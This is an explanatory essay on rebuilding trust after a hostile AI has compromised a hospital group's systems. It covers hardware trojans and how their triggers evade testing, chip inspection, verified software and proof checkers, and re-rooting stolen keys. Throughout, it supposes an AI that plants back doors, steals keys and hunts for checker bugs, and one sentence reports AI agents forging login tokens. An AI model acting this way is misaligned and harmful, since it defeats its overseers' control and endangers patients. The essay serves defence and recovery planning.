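Engineers describe a new chip in code, often adding ready-made blocks from other companies. Design software then turns the code into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. This software is a kind of compiler, so a doctored version could add circuits that are not in the code. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) describes the design stage as particularly vulnerable because of this software and the blocks from other companies.

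Most chip designers send the finished layout to another company's factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a remote attacker could alter the file in transit or break into the factory's file storage. The factory would then make the altered chip by its normal process, so an AI might be able to do this without an accomplice. After manufacture, somebody could still swap the chip or add another one beside it.

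Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in the silicon of a chip in ordinary use. Takshashila attributes this partly to how hard a well-designed trojan is to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. Most real back doors in chips are probably simpler, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. For example, a chip may have a manufacturing mode in which everything is open, and an attacker may find a way to turn it back on.

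Attackers have already tampered with finished devices. In October 2026 Ledger, which makes small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, announced that some units from an authorised reseller contained an implant. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, puts the resulting theft at about $100 million. Antipov (2026), in *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы*, describes how thieves had also replaced the main chip in two older devices made by Trezor, a competitor. When the owner's PC checked the firmware, the substitute chip supplied a copy of the genuine firmware, passed the check and then ran its own. By December, Trezor had identified implants in three devices of another model, the Safe 5 (EconoTimes, *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices*, 2026).

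These implants were separate parts, which a specialist can see after opening the case. Changes to the silicon itself can be much harder to see.

### A transistor that is always on

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. Depending on the dopant, a region has extra electrons or too few, and a transistor needs neighbouring regions of opposite types. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could disable chosen transistors by swapping the dopants and changing nothing else.

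A simple example is an inverter, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One transistor connects its output to the power supply, which stands for 1, and another connects it to ground, which stands for 0. With the wrong dopants, the first becomes a permanent connection and the second loses its link to ground. The inverter then always outputs 1, although its wires and the shapes of its transistors haven't changed.

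Becker and colleagues worked out on paper how to apply this to the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage encrypts a 128-bit random number *c* with a 128-bit random key *k*. The trojan fixes every bit of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c*, so the output depends on only *n* random bits. With *n* = 32 there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, few enough for an attacker who knows the fixed bits to try them all. The output still passes a standard set of randomness tests, because encryption makes even a predictable sequence look random. The altered generator also passes its built-in self-test, which feeds in a fixed value and compares a checksum of the result with the expected checksum.

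### A trigger made from a capacitor

A dopant change of this kind is hard to see, but it is also hard to give it a complicated trigger. If it is always active, ordinary testing is more likely to expose it. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) instead added a tiny circuit, which is easier to see but does nothing until a program triggers it. They manufactured the chip using an open-source processor design.

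The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. It draws a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches from 0 to 1. Each switch raises the capacitor's voltage by

Δ*V* = *C*_unit (*V*_DD − *V*_0) / (*C*_unit + *C*_main)

where *C*_main is the size of the main capacitor, *C*_unit that of a smaller one that feeds it, *V*_DD the supply voltage and *V*_0 the voltage so far. Suppose the supply is 1 volt and the main capacitor is nine times the size of the small one, so that each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Ignoring leakage, the voltage after *m* switches is 1 − 0.9^*m*, which passes half a volt on the seventh. If the wire goes quiet, the charge leaks away within microseconds and the count starts again.

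Yang and colleagues picked a wire that ordinary programs seldom switch and connected the trigger to the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges. An attacker's program with no special permissions could then give itself full control by switching the wire rapidly. This worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and standard test programs never set it off. The trigger took up less than 0.08% of the chip. A version in ordinary digital logic would have needed 91 cells, the small standard circuits, such as logic gates, that make up most of a chip.

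### Photographing every cell

A laboratory can look for such changes by photographing a chip and comparing the images with the chip's layout. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues published a full trial of this method, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which covered chips from four manufacturing generations. Engineers name each generation by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller transistors.

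Instead of manufacturing altered chips, one team made ten changes to each chip's layout file, so that the file no longer matched the real chip. Four of the changes stood for added cells and six for replaced ones. A second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to find the differences:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
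|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Planted changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of photography | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Specialists could examine the 517 false alarms by hand, and dust or debris had caused many of them. The three misses matter more because all involved replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and processors in new PCs are even more tightly packed.

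Better software has since found all the replaced cells in the same photographs. But the first team had chosen its changes at random, and Dorschel and colleagues showed that a careful attacker could make changes that are harder to detect. In every generation's cell library, they found pairs of cells that do opposite things but look almost or exactly the same from the back. Swapping two such cells in a 28 nm design for a small processor was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged, though they tested this only in simulation.

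Designers can prevent attackers from swapping a cell for a lookalike by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. At 28 nm this meant avoiding nine types of cell, which made the chip 0.013% larger. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Attackers could also still change the dopants. A special form of electron microscopy can reveal such changes, but imaging a whole chip that way would be expensive and difficult.

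This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so a laboratory can only check samples. One sample may be enough if the attacker changed the layout file, because every chip made from that file has the same change. But if the attacker instead swapped 1% of the chips in a delivery, a random sample of ten will miss all the substitutes about 90% of the time.

The laboratory also needs a layout file it can trust. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is harmless. If the AI altered it on the designer's own computers, the chip will match the altered file. A copy from before the attack would help, as would a published design that many people have stored. Without either, specialists would have to work out the chip's logic from the photographs. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) surveys this field.

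### Looking through the back of a chip

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, wanted owners to be able to inspect the chip they actually use. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes his method, which works because silicon lets infrared light through. The owner shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip, and the light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest metal wires and reaches a camera. Ordinary camera sensors can detect a little of this light once the filter that normally blocks it is removed. The chip stays on its circuit board and still works afterwards.

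The method needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many phone chips and many larger processors come in such packages. If a chip is sealed in black plastic, the plastic would have to be removed first.

Huang's sharpest picture shows about 1.1 microns (1,100 nm) per pixel, close to the limit for this light. A logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall, so the camera can't make out single gates. It can show the number and size of memory blocks and a recognisable texture in areas of logic, but not changed dopants or a pair of swapped cells.

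Huang proposes combining infrared pictures of the chip with a self-test inside it. A small trojan should disturb the test, and a trojan that fakes the right answers needs extra circuitry. If the test mixes in enough of the chip's working state, that circuitry becomes large enough to see in infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm, based on a rough calculation and not an experiment. The trigger in A2 measured about 6.4 by 2 microns, so it would cover around a dozen pixels. An owner might notice it by comparing the picture with one of a clean chip, though nobody appears to have tried this.

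Huang has since designed a chip for this kind of inspection, the Baochip-1x. Its package leaves the back of the chip visible. Most of its logic design is public, but some parts, including the USB circuitry, remain closed.

Other makers may make their hardware harder to inspect in order to protect it from thieves. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. A barrier that keeps attackers from probing a chip through its back could also keep the owner from looking inside.

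### Old production lines

Chips made with older processes are easier to inspect because their features are larger. Factories usually show their cell libraries and manufacturing rules only to customers who sign a secrecy agreement, but in 2020 Google and the American chipmaker SkyWater published them for a 130 nm process. GlobalFoundries later did the same for a 180 nm process, as did the German institute IHP for another 130 nm process. Designers using these processes can therefore publish a complete layout, and anyone can compare a finished chip with it.

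A gate in SkyWater's most common library is about 2.7 microns tall, or two to three pixels in Huang's sharpest picture. An owner might therefore notice a missing or added gate, but probably not a gate swapped for a similar one. The factory could also change the dopants without the owner noticing.

Open manufacturing is still a small business and depends on these old lines. Efabless, the best-known company that combined many customers' designs into one production run, closed in March 2025. Organisers including Tiny Tapeout and wafer.space have kept such runs going.

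### Choosing the circuit after manufacture

A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip of general-purpose logic blocks that its owner can connect to form circuits, including a processor. A saboteur at the factory doesn't know which block will later hold a key or a privilege bit, so they have trouble choosing what to alter. Johansson (2014), in *nasty attack vector to consider*, welcomed this argument in a discussion among developers of open security hardware, but suggested jokingly that Turing's work rules out validating the result.

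Huang's Precursor, a handheld device for storing secrets, has an FPGA configured as a simple processor. Its owner can read the processor's design, rebuild it and give it a physical layout different from everyone else's, but can't easily check the FPGA's fixed circuits, which include the part that loads the design. The software that converts the design into settings for this FPGA is closed-source, so it raises the same problem as an unchecked compiler.

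### Boards of simple parts

The computers that are easiest to check have no processor chip. Hobbyists build them from logic chips that contain a few gates each, or from single transistors. The wires are visible, and a person can measure any signal with a probe. A chip with four two-input gates has only 256 combinations of inputs, so its owner can test them all. Testing every combination could still miss a hidden circuit that activates only after a long sequence of inputs, but the chip has little room for one, and its maker can't know what the chip will be used for.

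Memory is the weak point of computers built from inspectable hardware because it needs so many transistors. Storing one bit usually takes about six, so 2 kilobytes would need nearly 100,000, about 30 times as many as the processor in a 1970s home computer had. Builders therefore use ordinary memory chips, which an owner can test but not see inside.

### A year for an hour's work

Suppose a build takes an hour on a computer that carries out ten billion instructions a second. That is 3.6 × 10^13 instructions. A computer that carries out one million a second would need 3.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 417 days.

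The table gives approximate figures for real machines, based on the assumption that each needs the same number of instructions. This overstates the performance of the last two, which need more instructions because they handle only eight bits at a time.

| Machine | Instructions per second | Working memory | Cost | Time for the build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baochip-1x | 350 million | 2 MB | Under $50 for a board | 29 hours |
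| Precursor | 100 million | 16 MB | About $600 | 4 days |
| Simple open processor at 130 nm | 50 million | A few KB on the chip | Over $10,000 for a small batch | 8 days |
| Board of logic chips (Gigatron) | 6 million | 32 KB | About $200 | 10 weeks |
| Board of single transistors (Monster 6502) | 20,000 | Up to 64 KB | Thousands of dollars | 57 years |

Even the faster machines couldn't finish the build in practice, because a modern compiler needs hundreds of megabytes of memory. The full bootstrap chain takes even longer. Jansen's runs took 17 to 18 hours on an ordinary computer, so they would take about 20 years at one ten-thousandth of the speed.

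### What to run on the slow machine

The first steps of the chain suit a slow machine. In March 2026 Orians, who created the early tools, pointed out in a bootstrapping chat channel (Guix hosts the logs) that everything from hex0 to the assembler M0 can run on a computer made of logic chips or individual transistors. M0 needs only a couple of kilobytes of memory to build a PC's startup firmware. The builder could keep the source files on punched paper tape or cassettes.

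This also helps with getting the seed onto a PC without using a suspect computer. Another participant suggested writing the first program on paper and entering it into a memory chip with a panel of switches. Somebody would still have to fit the new firmware to a PC, which is easiest on a model with open firmware.

A third developer has modified the first program to print the next program's source while building it. Later software can't alter a paper printout. The printout is reliable only for code that hasn't yet run, because a compromised program could print a clean version of its own source.

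Checking hashes is practical too. If hashing takes about 100 instructions per byte, a 100-megabyte source archive needs ten billion instructions, which takes under three hours at a million instructions a second and under two minutes on a Precursor. The slow machine can read the archive in small pieces, so it doesn't have to keep the whole archive in memory.

The slow machine should also do the signing. A signature covers only the file's hash and takes perhaps ten million instructions, so the machine would need only seconds. The signing key would also be on a machine with very little other software. If the person who approves a release checks the hash on this machine before signing, a compromised PC can't substitute another file unnoticed.

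GCC, Linux and the hospital's own programs have to be built and run on fast computers. The hospital might need only two or three slow, inspectable machines, or could rely on a national body that keeps some. The hospital can use these machines to confirm that four thousand PCs received the intended software, but not that the PCs' processors will run it faithfully.

### Comparing processors of unrelated origin

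Defenders can check the fast builds by repeating them on several kinds of processor. Each computer compiles the same source for the same target, such as an Intel server, and the slow machine compares the hashes of the results. The builds must be reproducible, and the compilers must give the same output whichever processor they run on. To get a false match, an attacker would have to make every processor introduce the same change.

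Computers from different brands can still share suppliers. AMD and Apple both use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and rival chip designers often buy their design software from the same few companies. A better set than one chosen by brand alone might include a recent Intel machine, a computer with an ARM processor from another factory, and an old PC that has been in a cupboard since before the attack. The old PC would be slow, but it might finish in days a job that would take a board of logic chips months.

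If two results differ, the defenders know only that something is wrong. A third machine may show which result is the outlier, but the two machines that agree could be the compromised ones, and the difference could also come from an ordinary bug. The defenders have to find the cause before installing either version.

Yang and colleagues suggested a continuous version of this idea, in which trusted processors monitor untrusted ones as they run. Ahmed, a computer scientist who wrote about A2 as a doctoral student, objects that this would be expensive and that nobody has explained where the trusted processors would come from. The machines in the table could check a few important calculations, but they are far too slow to keep up with a modern server.

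Comparing results also can't expose a trojan that doesn't change them. A processor could build Linux correctly and still leak a key, or contain a trigger like A2's that no program has yet set off. Comparison doesn't work for random numbers either, because two uncompromised generators should produce different outputs. The defender can instead take strings of random bits *r*_1 and *r*_2 from two unrelated chips and use *r*_1 ⊕ *r*_2, the same operation as in the one-time pad. As long as neither chip has access to the other's output, the result is fully random if either string is. For a long-lived key, the second string can come from coin tosses.

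## Software with machine-checked proofs

Even if several unrelated computers produce identical programs from the same source code, the hospital group still doesn't know whether the source contains a back door. For some programs, researchers have proved mathematically that the code does what a written specification requires. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could do this for every program, but people can still find a proof for a particular program, especially if they designed it to make the proof easier.

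### What a proof covers

A *specification* describes in a precise logical language what a program may do. A proof of correctness shows that the program never does anything else:

behaviours(program) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The proof covers every possible input, including a secret trigger that no tester would think to try. But it depends on assumptions, typically that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor works as its manual describes.

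The specification also has to rule out unwanted behavior. If the specification for a login program requires only that anyone who types the right password gets in, Thompson's doctored login program meets it, even though it also lets in anyone who types "codenih". The specification must also require that nobody without the right password gets in.

Researchers can combine proofs about different layers. If a binary does only what its source code allows, and the source code does only what the specification allows, then the binary does only what the specification allows. This works only if both proofs use exactly the same definition of the source language.

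### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. It is small because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs, and controls which memory each program can use and which other programs it can contact. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, its developers completed the main proof, that the C code implements the specification, on July 29, 2009.

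Researchers later proved that seL4 can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. The developers compile the kernel with GCC, which probably has bugs and may interpret C differently from the proof (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). A separate set of tools therefore proves that the compiled kernel behaves the same way as the C code. If a doctored compiler added a back door to the kernel, this proof should fail.

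The proofs go further on some processors than on others. The picture below comes from seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and from more recent results by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work:

| Processor | C code meets the specification | Kernel keeps programs' data separate | Compiled kernel matches the C code |
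|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit ARM | Proved | Proved (completed in August 2026) | Not proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The hospital's PCs have x86 processors, for which the proofs are weakest. The proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single core.

seL4 couldn't replace Windows on those PCs anyway, because it offers none of the services that ordinary applications need. A more realistic use would be a gateway on a 64-bit ARM board. The hospital could run an old Linux system in a virtual machine there, and seL4 would let it communicate only through channels that the hospital had chosen.

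### Compilers with proofs

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed the C compiler CompCert in France, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of software verification. CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles, whereas seL4's tools check each compiled kernel separately. Any code CompCert produces does only what the C source allows. The proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

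But CompCert's proof covers only its source code. Users build CompCert with an ordinary compiler for another language, OCaml, and a tampered version of that compiler could insert a back door into CompCert.

CakeML, a project that has its own programming language, avoids this by compiling its compiler inside a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them:

1. The researchers define the compiler as a set of mathematical functions and prove that it translates programs correctly.
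2. A tool turns these functions into a program in the CakeML language, and proves that the program computes the same results.
3. The proof assistant applies the compiler functions to that program, one logical step at a time. This produces the compiler's machine code, together with a theorem that the code is correct.

The CakeML compiler isn't built with an older compiler, so it can't inherit a back door from one. But the proof assistant still runs on an ordinary computer. The researchers have also run the compiler on Silver, a simple processor they verified and loaded onto an FPGA. The CakeML project now lists this hardware work as idle.

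### Testing the proofs against bugs and attackers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of testing at the University of Utah with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

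The wrong code that CompCert produced came from parts of the compiler without a proof. After its developers fixed those parts, about six processor-years of testing found no more wrong code. The researchers also found that CompCert's description of one processor left out the limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction. The next tool in the build caught this error.

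This is strong evidence that proofs prevent accidental mistakes, but weaker evidence about deliberate back doors, because random testing would almost never hit a secret trigger.

Trials by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested software in a different way, by having hackers attack it. DARPA's *HACMS* describes how hired hackers quickly took over the flight computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Researchers then divided the helicopter's software into isolated partitions, using seL4 and other verified code. The hackers had six weeks to break in again and failed.

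DARPA next gave the attackers control of the partition that ran the helicopter's camera, and they couldn't break out of it. The agency repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the attacks used rogue camera software and an infected USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect flight safety.

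DARPA's researchers changed the design and added proofs at the same time, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The attackers were also people with a deadline. An AI could try far more attacks, but extra effort wouldn't help it break a property that the proof guarantees, so it would have to find a weakness the proof doesn't cover.

### Where the proofs stop

An attacker could still target the parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions and 1,200 lines of startup code as unproved. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and they don't cover the firmware that runs before the kernel.

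Device drivers are a larger gap. Network cards and disk controllers can often write directly to memory, so a faulty or malicious driver could use one to overwrite the kernel. A circuit called an IOMMU can restrict such writes, but seL4's verified versions don't yet account for it. Smaller drivers would be easier to verify. Heiser compares a 569-line network driver for an seL4-based operating system with a 4,775-line Linux driver for the same device.

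Programs can also leak secrets through timing. Two programs that share a processor share its caches, so one can learn about the other by timing its own memory requests. Sison (2026) reports that researchers couldn't close some of these leaks on the x86 and ARM processors they examined, because the processors had no instruction to clear some of the shared state.

Recent fixes to seL4 suggest that these gaps matter in practice. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit ARM, one of the processor architectures with the most complete proofs. The flaw was in the kernel's cache management, which the proofs assume is correct. The next major release fixed more problems in code without proofs, including some that Anthropic had reported.

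Joining the existing pieces into one verified computer would take a lot of work, because they don't fit together. seL4 is written in C, which CakeML doesn't compile, and CakeML's verified processor uses its own instruction set. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes building a new set of parts instead. In five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents that produced an application, a verified compiler, a small system program to run the application, and a RISC-V processor design, which then went to a chip factory. Hickey verified the links between the layers one at a time, but the factory could still have altered the chip.

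### Accepting a proof from a hostile AI

Checking a formal proof doesn't take great ingenuity, even if finding it did. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. One rule is that from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" you may conclude "*q*". A *proof checker* compares each step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they invent. It will also reject an invalid proof written to deceive. If the hospital asks a suspect AI to scan a program for back doors, it has to trust the AI's answer, but if it asks for a proof instead, it needs to trust only the checker, the computer running it, and the statement being proved.

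Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to make its proof checker as trustworthy as possible. The checker is small, and in 2020 it could verify a library of tens of thousands of mathematical proofs in under 0.2 seconds. A machine 10,000 times slower, such as a board of simple logic chips, would need about half an hour if it had enough memory. Carneiro aims to prove, within Metamath Zero, that the checker's machine code accepts only valid proofs. A doctored checker could approve a false proof of its own correctness, so a defender should also run that proof through an unrelated checker.

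### Flawed checkers and wrong theorems

Proof checkers have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant behind CompCert. Most users would never run into such a bug, but a hostile AI would have a reason to look for one.

Programs that must determine for themselves whether code is safe are more complicated and offer more to exploit. Linux has one that examines small programs before running them inside the kernel. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Anthropic's model Claude found over a hundred errors in this checker. One, present since 2020, let a user gain extra privileges.

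A proof file can also attack the machine that checks it. Lean, the proof language that most AI projects use, lets a file run its own code while the computer compiles it, and this code can add statements that the checker never examines. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a defence in which only the text of the proof leaves the AI's environment, and a clean copy of Lean compiles it in isolation. Another program then sends every statement through a fresh checker and allows only three standard *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof. The user must still trust the checker, this program and the isolation.

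Defenders can run a proof through several independent checkers in case one has a bug. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But all the checkers will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, even though nobody had a motive to cheat. For software written or verified by a suspect AI, people should write the specification themselves, or at least read all of it.

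### How AI has changed the cost

The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. That proof took 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 for each. The extra length matters little because a computer checks the proof. People still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

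AI has translated existing proofs even faster. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a job people had expected to take years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks. In both cases people had already worked out the argument, but they have seldom done this for the software a hospital uses.

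Agents have also begun to verify ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that certain test programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on inputs under 64 megabytes. A back door that works without crashing could satisfy that specification.

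In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy 4,071 functions of the main Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. The work led to 418 bug reports, but it covers only 16% of the interpreter and relies on tests to show that the copies behave like the original.

Proofs about source code can miss tampering during the build. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) gives 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, the library that contained the xz back door. Because that back door entered through a build script, proofs about the C code would not have ruled it out.

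Proofs about machine code avoid this problem and are the most useful kind for recovery. The hospital could store the proof before an attack and afterwards check that it applies to the exact binary it plans to install, without trusting the compiler or the build server. *AlphaProof Code*, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026), describes such proofs for the encryption library of the messaging app Signal on 64-bit ARM. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines would be a big job, but many organisations could share it.

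This work has only just begun for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program from startup to exit. Even a routine that compares two pieces of text had 316 instructions in the version Leip's team had to verify, while a simple RISC-V version had 14. The proof applies to one processor model and assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, so an implant in the Linux kernel or the firmware could still change what the program does.

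## Replacing compromised keys and certificate authorities

A rebuilt computer checks signatures to determine which updates to install and which servers may receive patient records. An attacker with the right keys can therefore compromise it again, even if no implant survived the rebuild. The hospital group has to assume that the AI copied every key it could reach during its six weeks of administrator access.

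Trust in most keys depends on other keys. When a browser connects to the hospital's website, the site presents a certificate that ties its public key to its name. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that vouches for who owns a public key, has signed that certificate. The authority's own key is usually signed with a higher key, and the chain ends at a *root key*, which computers accept only because somebody put it on a list in their software. Many large organisations also run a private authority for their internal servers and staff accounts.

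### A thief can announce a successor too

Suppose the AI has copied the root key of the hospital's private certificate authority. The hospital makes a new root key and announces it to every computer. The computers will accept the announcement only if it is signed with a key they already trust, and that key is the stolen one. The AI can sign a rival announcement, and the computers have no way to distinguish it from the genuine one. Sending the new root key in a software update doesn't help if the AI also has the key used to sign updates.

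Computers can safely accept a message signed with a stolen key only if it revokes that key, meaning it declares the key no longer valid. An AI that sent this message would lose the access the key gave it, although it might do so to cause an outage. A hospital whose key was stolen can therefore use that key to sign the revocation, but not to introduce a replacement.

The new root has to arrive by a route that doesn't depend on any of the old keys:

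1. Generate the new root key on a clean computer that has never been on a network, in front of witnesses. One of the slow, inspectable machines described earlier would do, with coin tosses for part of the randomness.
2. Split the private key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can use it together.
3. Hash the new public key. The result is a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits, which the witnesses copy onto paper.
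4. Publish the fingerprint through channels the AI doesn't control: in print, in person, and through several independent bodies.
5. Install the new root on each rebuilt machine by hand, after comparing its fingerprint with the printed one.
6. Use the root to certify new keys for the authorities beneath it, and use those to certify new keys for servers, staff and devices. A new certificate for an old key would leave the thief with a valid identity.
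7. Withdraw the old root and everything that depends on it.

Phone calls are a poor choice for step 4 because an AI can imitate voices. Step 5 is the most expensive, but technicians already have to visit each machine to rewrite its firmware.

### Splitting a key

The usual way to do step 2 is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover a secret, 5. The dealer chooses a small prime, 17, and a random slope, say 8, then gives the holders the values of 5 + 8*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Their shares are 13, 4 and 12. The first two holders can recover the secret by calculating 2 × 13 − 4 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits that share with some slope. To require *k* holders, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree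 *k* − 1 instead of a line. As with the one-time pad, greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker who has too few shares.

The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the computer that combines them then has the whole key. A simple alternative is to give each holder a separate, complete key and configure every machine to require *k* valid signatures. Requiring three out of five is reasonable for a hospital group, because it tolerates two lost keys or two dishonest holders.

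The best-known example of such care is the protection of the root key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. The key is managed by IANA, part of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists about four formal signing events a year, attended by representatives of the internet's technical community. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires shares from five of seven holders to recover the key that decrypts the root key's backups.

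### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted worldwide, and the Dutch government used its certificates for many online services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated a break-in there and reported in *Black Tulip* (2012) that an intruder entered the network on June 17, 2011, took over all eight servers that issued certificates, and created at least 531 false ones starting on July 10. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware designed to prevent copying, but staff had apparently left the hardware unlocked, so the intruder could use the keys without copying them.

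DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19, cancelled the false certificates it found and didn't tell the public. It missed one for Google's sites, which somebody used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google.

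Nobody could repair this by revoking certificates one at a time, because the intruder had tampered with the logs and DigiNotar's databases contained serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's root within days of the forum post. The Dutch government took over the company's operations on September 3. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for about a week to give public services time to find other certificates, which left Dutch users exposed for longer. DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20.

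The repair was fast because the browser makers' update keys had not been compromised and other authorities could take over. An AI that had also stolen the update keys would have left no quick way to remove the root.

### Public logs of certificates

Google engineers responded to cases like DigiNotar's by designing *certificate transparency*, a system of public logs that domain owners can search for certificates they never requested. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to include it, typically within a day. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018.

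A log must not be able to drop an entry quietly, so it arranges its entries in a *hash tree*. With four certificates whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree is

*t* = hash(hash(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ hash(*c* ‖ *d*))

Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and combines them into *t* = hash(hash(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ hash(*c* ‖ *d*)). Altering any certificate changes *t*. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the log supplies *d* and hash(*a* ‖ *b*), and anyone can recalculate *t* from these and *c*. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes per proof.

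The hospital group could search the public logs for every certificate issued in its name during the six weeks, even if its own records were lost. But the logs can only reveal a false certificate, not prevent its use, and an AI might finish using it before the owner looks. An AI that had also stolen the logs' signing keys could sign promises to log certificates and never add them. Independent observers can catch this by checking that promised certificates appear and that everyone sees the same version of the log. The hospital group's private authority is a bigger gap, because its certificates normally don't go into public logs.

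### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

Many organisations use a single login service that checks each user's password and issues a signed token for email and other services. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge these tokens, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with leftover key material. Forged tokens bypass the login service, so changing every password does not stop the thief, and the service records no suspicious login.

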